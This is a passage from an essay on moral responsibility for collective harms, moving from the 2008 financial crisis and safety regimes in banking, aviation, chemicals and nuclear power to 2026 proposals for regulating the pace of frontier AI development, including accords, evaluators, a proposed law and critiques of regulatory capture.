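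*The Moral Mathematics and Responsibilities of Financial Crises* uses Parfit's ideas to argue that society should not punish individuals for the harm of the 2008 crisis but should hold their firms accountable. That conclusion does not follow from Parfit's example, in which each torturer acts wrongly. The argument is more convincing about punishment than about fault, because it would be unfair to punish someone for a $10 trillion crisis that they made very slightly more likely. It does not excuse someone who lied to an investor, since the lie is wrong whether or not a crisis follows.

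### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article. He thought that each official should still answer for their own contribution, and that blaming only the person at the top, or everyone equally, would weaken responsibility.

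Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that an organisation can itself be to blame. A committee can reach a decision that most of its members oppose, even though everyone votes honestly. Suppose a bank's three directors vote separately on whether the borrowers are sound and whether house prices will hold, and the bank buys a set of loans only if a majority says yes to each question. If one director says yes to both and the other two each say yes to a different one, both questions pass by two votes to one, and the bank buys loans that two of its three directors think it should reject.

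| | Are the borrowers sound? | Will house prices hold? | Should the bank buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | The bank buys |

Two of the three directors think the purchase is a mistake, but the bank buys because a majority answers "yes" to each question. Pettit argued that in such cases the group may be responsible for an outcome even though no member is.

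Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick". On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they acted freely, their action contributed to it, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do something less likely to contribute. Someone who votes for a decision is not excused by the fact that it would have passed without their vote. If all three directors had voted for a fraud, each would have been responsible for it, although any two votes would have been enough.

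A responsibility gap is a harm that a group causes but for which no member can fairly be held fully responsible. In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Braham and van Hees accept that committees can produce such gaps. In the example, Directors A and B answered both questions honestly. But there is no gap if either could have foreseen the result of the voting procedure and could have asked for a direct vote on the purchase.

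In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2017) show that for a large class of decisions, a procedure without a dictator can rule out responsibility gaps only if it allows responsibility to fragment, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Fragmentation seems to describe the 2008 crisis better than a gap does. Some valuers were responsible for inflated valuations, some analysts for inflated ratings and some officials for weak lending standards, but nobody was responsible for the whole crisis.

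Blaming organisations works better for banks than for markets. A bank has procedures for weighing evidence and making decisions, and can change them. The banking system has no such procedures, so there is no group agent to blame for what the banks do together. But blaming only the bank can leave shareholders paying for the decisions of employees who mostly lose nothing. Griffin reports that after the large settlements, employees who had worked on the mortgage securities kept their jobs and won promotion at about the same rate as comparable colleagues.

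### Duties without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people can share responsibility for a harmful system without being to blame for it. Someone who buys clothes made in a sweatshop usually breaks no rule and intends no harm, but helps keep the system going. Young thought such people have a duty to work with others to change the system, and that this duty is greater for those who have more power over it or gain more from it. She reserved blame for people who had done something specifically wrong.

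In *Moral Responsibility for Systemic Financial Risk* (2019), Moggia applies ideas of this kind to the trade in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Standard theories of business ethics are hard to apply to this trade because the traders imposed a risk rather than a certain harm, nobody coordinated them, and each knew little about the whole market. Moggia argues that banks nevertheless have obligations because of their connections to the people at risk.

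The advantage of this approach is that a bank cannot escape its duty by showing that its contribution was small. But a duty to help change a system is vague, and a bank could claim to meet it by attending conferences on financial stability unless someone specifies which rules it should support and what it should disclose.

### "If I stop, someone worse will take my place"

People who accept that their work is dangerous often say that a worse competitor would replace them if they stopped. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores a person's special responsibility for what they do, as opposed to what others do.

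The defence can fail even if only consequences matter. Let *f* be the share of a firm's activity that others would take over if it left, and *k* how many times more dangerous that activity would be in their hands. Leaving increases the danger only if

*f* × *k* > 1

If a competitor quits and others take over all of its work, the total danger increases if they are even slightly more dangerous, but if they take over only half, they would have to be more than twice as dangerous for it to increase.

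For this defence to hold, the firm must also be more careful in practice than its replacement would be, not just intend to be. Its presence must not make its rivals hurry so much that the benefit of its care disappears. It must also have no better option, such as staying in business while supporting a strict rule for everyone.

Some mortgage lenders could have made a fairly good case that they were not at fault. Griffin reports that the lenders with the most misreporting gained market share until 2006, so a careful lender who withdrew would probably have lost business to a worse one. In October 2007 Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of the rating agency Moody's, told his board that parts of the market penalised quality, because issuers chose whichever agency demanded the least protection for the highest rating. But investors trusted only a few agencies, so they would have had reason to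 ask why if Moody's had publicly refused to rate the worst securities.

*Racing to the Precipice* models evenly matched teams that cut precautions to win, and the number of teams makes a large difference. The table below extends that model, assuming a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It shows the chance of disaster if one team stays but takes whatever precautions reduce the danger most, and the chance of disaster if that team leaves and nobody replaces it.

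| Teams at the start | All race | One stays and is more careful | One leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 43% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 79% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Leaving does more good than staying because the remaining teams face less competition and become more careful. This is especially true when there are few teams, and the race ends if only one is left.

These results assume that the others notice the departure and respond. If they carry on as before, or a similar team replaces the one that left, leaving achieves nothing, and staying and being careful is slightly better. The defence therefore depends mostly on whether a replacement would appear. That is likely in a market with thousands of small lenders, where customers can easily switch to another. It is less likely in an industry with a few firms that each need scarce experts and billions of dollars'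 worth of equipment.

### Developers who warn of the danger

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they continued to build more capable systems. A banker in 2006 could say he had not expected house prices to fall, but these executives cannot say they had not thought of a disaster, which makes it harder for them to excuse any carelessness by claiming ignorance.

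Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that position to others. The company calls this a bet in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It accepts that a wiser and better coordinated world would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure, but says it takes full responsibility for its own actions.

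The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is plausible, since several companies and countries are trying to build it, but when it arrives also matters. If one leading developer stopped, its rivals could hire some of its staff and win its customers, but they might still need extra months or years to reach the same point, and that time could be valuable for safety research. A developer that has sped up the whole field can't use the field's pace as an excuse without counting its own contribution to it.

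Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a developer is safer than its replacement would be. Every company can believe that it is, but they cannot all be right. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The promise fits the replacement argument, since a developer has no reason to keep racing a competitor that is just as careful. But it is of little use if each company decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough.

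Anthropic weakened its case by dropping its promise to pause, and the case would be stronger if its safeguards did not depend on its rivals. The delays it announced in 2026 count in its favour, as does Amodei's call for a legal waiting period that would bind Anthropic too. A developer that campaigns for such a law despite the cost to its own business is doing what most banks failed to do before 2008. It could still be careless in releasing a particular model before the law exists.

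## What can stop the process

A law binding all AI developers would address the pressure they put on one another, but it would do little about banks that borrow more after good years or engineers who get used to a warning sign. Those problems have their own remedies, some of which have been in use long enough to judge how well they work.

### Buffers that rise in booms

A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's assets that must be funded with its owners' money. It limits leverage and makes the owners bear more of any loss. But a fixed minimum still lets banks borrow more in good years, because profits add capital that can support new loans. In a slump, it can also push every bank to cut lending at once, as in Goodhart's example.

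In 2000 Spain introduced a macroprudential rule (one meant to protect the whole financial system) that addressed both problems. It made banks set money aside for the losses they could expect over many years, not just for loans already going bad. Suppose a bank loses 10 on its loans in an average year but only 3 in a good one. It still sets aside 10 every year, so its reserve grows by 7 in each good year and reaches 35 after five of them. If losses then jump to 40, the bank pays 10 from that year's income and 30 from the reserve.

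Without the rule, the bank would count the extra 7 as profit. If it aimed for a leverage of 10, it would borrow and lend another 63. When the bad year came, the unexpected loss of 30 would force it to shed 270 of assets.

Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena, José-Luis Peydró and Jesús Saurina measured the rule's effects in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017). The rule affected some banks more than others, and Spain keeps a register of business loans, so the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same firm at the same time. This rules out differences in firms' need for credit as an explanation for the results. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer raised lending to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

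The rule did much less to restrain the boom. The most affected banks cut their lending, but firms borrowed from other banks instead. Spain still had one of Europe's largest housing booms, and in 2012 its government borrowed about €41 billion from European partners to rescue banks. Spain's experience is good evidence that buffers soften a slump, but not that buffers of that size can prevent one.

Lending can also move to banks that the rules don't cover. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), by Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek, found that when British regulators raised banks' capital requirements, branches of foreign banks, which were exempt, replaced about a third of the lost lending.

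### Stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a specified disaster. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest US banks and told ten of them to raise another $75 billion of capital between them. The government promised to supply whatever the banks couldn't raise from investors, so the regulators could publish bad results without starting a run. The European regulators' test in 2011 was less successful. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed it in July and needed a rescue in October.

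Testing firms one at a time also misses the effect of everyone selling together, which is what went wrong with LDI funds. After the gilt crisis, the Bank of England said such funds should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least about 2.5 percentage points, up from the one point it had tested for in 2018. In 2024 it published an exercise in which about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms said how they would react to the same shock. A second round took account of the combined effect of their first answers. This tests for collective selling much better, though firms may behave differently when their own money is at stake.

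### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names from the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports.

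Protection from punishment seems to make people report more. In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, a safety group, says that reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year.

It is harder to show that reporting prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also got better simulators and collision warnings. The number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is, because people choose what to report.

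Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The aviation regulator had the information to see the danger but had not closed the helicopter route.

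In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed requiring AI developers to report safety incidents promptly. California already requires this for the most serious incidents. Aviation's experience suggests also collecting reports of events that did no harm and protecting the employees who send them.

### Self-regulation with and without sanctions

Industries sometimes try to restrain themselves. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. For years the programme did not require outside checks, and the trade association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

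*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, used pollution data from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation.

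The programme may have worked better against accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may keep a promise even without the threat of sanctions when doing so protects them too.

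American nuclear operators built a stricter system after the Three Mile Island accident. They feared that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business, which is why Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the system *Hostages of Each Other*. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and bad grades can raise insurance costs.

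The institute could also threaten a chief executive's job. In 1987 the government's nuclear regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter about its management, and the chief executive soon left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much less common across the industry during the 1980s, although stricter government regulation was probably part of the reason.

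Nuclear operators had two advantages over AI developers. Most sold electricity in separate areas, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. A regulator could also shut down their plants. But AI developers share the operators' fear that one company's accident will damage the rest.

### When a promise is enough

The two payoff tables at the start show when competitors need sanctions. In the stag hunt, a firm wants to be careful if it thinks its rival probably will be, so reliable information may be enough. Suppose Firm A thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that Firm B is careful, and so plans to rush. An evaluator who is right 80 percent of the time then reports that Firm B is careful. The chance that it really is rises to

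(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

and Firm A should now be careful.

In the prisoner's dilemma the report changes nothing, because Firm A gains 1 by rushing even when it is certain that Firm B is careful. It needs a penalty. If inspectors catch a share *q* of the firms that rush and fine each one *F*, care pays only when

*q* × *F* > 1

If they catch half, the fine has to be more than 2, twice what the firm gains by rushing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes.

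The game that developers are playing may depend on the decision they face. A company that fears losing control of a far more capable model has little desire to build one if it knows nobody else will. But a company can gain more by skipping two weeks of testing on an ordinary product when its rivals don't skip theirs.

### What AI companies have proposed

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. An open letter is not binding, and there are no inspections or penalties to enforce it. Amodei took up the phrase for his essay of 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. More detailed proposals followed.

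| Proposal | Who is bound | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's evaluators, 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Loss of reputation |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies that signed | Each company's own team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's proposed law, 30 November | Every frontier developer under US law | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company | Regulators could block a model; lawsuits remain possible |
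| OpenAI's limits, 30 November | Developers that adopt shared standards | Not specified | Not specified |

Only the first step of Amodei's September plan bound Anthropic. Under that step, evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. The other two steps called for coordination, first among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

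Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure the models do not hack other systems. They also agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law later. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

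Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. This matters because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as the rating agencies did before 2008. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories reduced their pollution. Similar rules would make the accord's auditors more credible.

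Amodei's proposed law is the only one of the four with a strong penalty. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not just before they sell it. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. A company that earns most of its revenue from recent models would lose far more from a blocked release than from a million-dollar fine.

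The law would also tie a developer's pace to its safety work by letting a regulator stop a model that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safeguards. Amodei would have a qualified agency set the levels and suggests no figures, so it is hard to tell how strict the law would be. He also describes Anthropic's own recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them if no law followed.

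In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far AI may exceed human capabilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. More information would solve that problem if the companies are in a stag hunt. UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

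OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. But the score also depends on how the developer divides the text. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a one-in-four chance, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a one-in-two chance. Both give the whole word the same chance, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 2. Developers would need to agree on a common method before a regulator could use perplexity to enforce a limit.

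### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small companies cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million.

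Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the historical example of the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. The column also argues that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is too close to Anthropic's investors to be independent.

Amodei's law would apply only to frontier developers, so most start-ups would pay nothing. That answers much of the complaint about fixed costs, but a new company would still have to pay once it reached the frontier, which is when it would become a serious rival. Exempting small companies also leaves a gap, because some people worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

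The column also criticized Amodei for saying nothing in September about liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. In November he said that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to set stricter rules. Both positions go against Anthropic's immediate interests. However, UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the part about overriding state laws. The final wording of a bill will be better evidence of the company's aims than an essay.

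UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI regulation is very public. His reply is reassuring about how a law would start, but less so about how officials would enforce it ten years later. Gujarat's experiment suggests that having a public body choose and pay the evaluators would be a practical safeguard.

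In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down whenever they liked, since they were the frontier. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he added that customers already avoid unreliable models and that the companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He is right that they did not need permission for the delays they have since announced. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, others would bear at least 85 percent of the cost, so the threat of lawsuits would give it too little reason to be careful.

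Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they are strong enough, because a company could meet a requirement to publish risk reports without taking it seriously. Companies would find it harder to comply with a ban in name only, but officials would still need a way to tell when a model had become too capable.

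### Competition law

AI companies that want to slow down together face the same legal obstacle as Chuck Prince's Citigroup, because American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to suspend that law so they could "form a cartel".

A good motive may not protect such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that Congress should decide whether competition was bad for safety.

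Companies can avoid the competition objection by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its evaluators. Agreeing on common safety tests is also easier to defend than agreeing on how fast to go. A law that set the pace for everyone would not be a private agreement, so the objection is a reason to prefer Amodei's November proposal to a deal between companies. Such a law would also let officials, rather than the companies, decide whether the public gains enough safety to justify the loss of competition.

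### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead were four months and Chinese developers kept their pace, two 60-day waiting periods could use it up. The real delay would probably be shorter, since a company could continue other research while it waited to use its newest model.

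Amodei proposes making the lead longer. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists his proposals, which include blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. He also wants stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models. To the extent that foreign developers learn by copying, a slower leader also gives them less to copy. But these controls may make China less willing to join an agreement, the third step of his September plan.

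The British study of foreign bank branches found that two-thirds of the reduction in lending remained even though some competitors escaped the rule, so a rule can help without covering everyone. Partial coverage is less reassuring for AI, where one reckless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but national rules would still reduce the number of developers who might do so. Governments have begun to discuss the risk that national rules would leave. The United States has agreed to set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and Hassabis has endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

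By the start of December, no new American law had followed Amodei's September essay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want to pass an AI bill. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.
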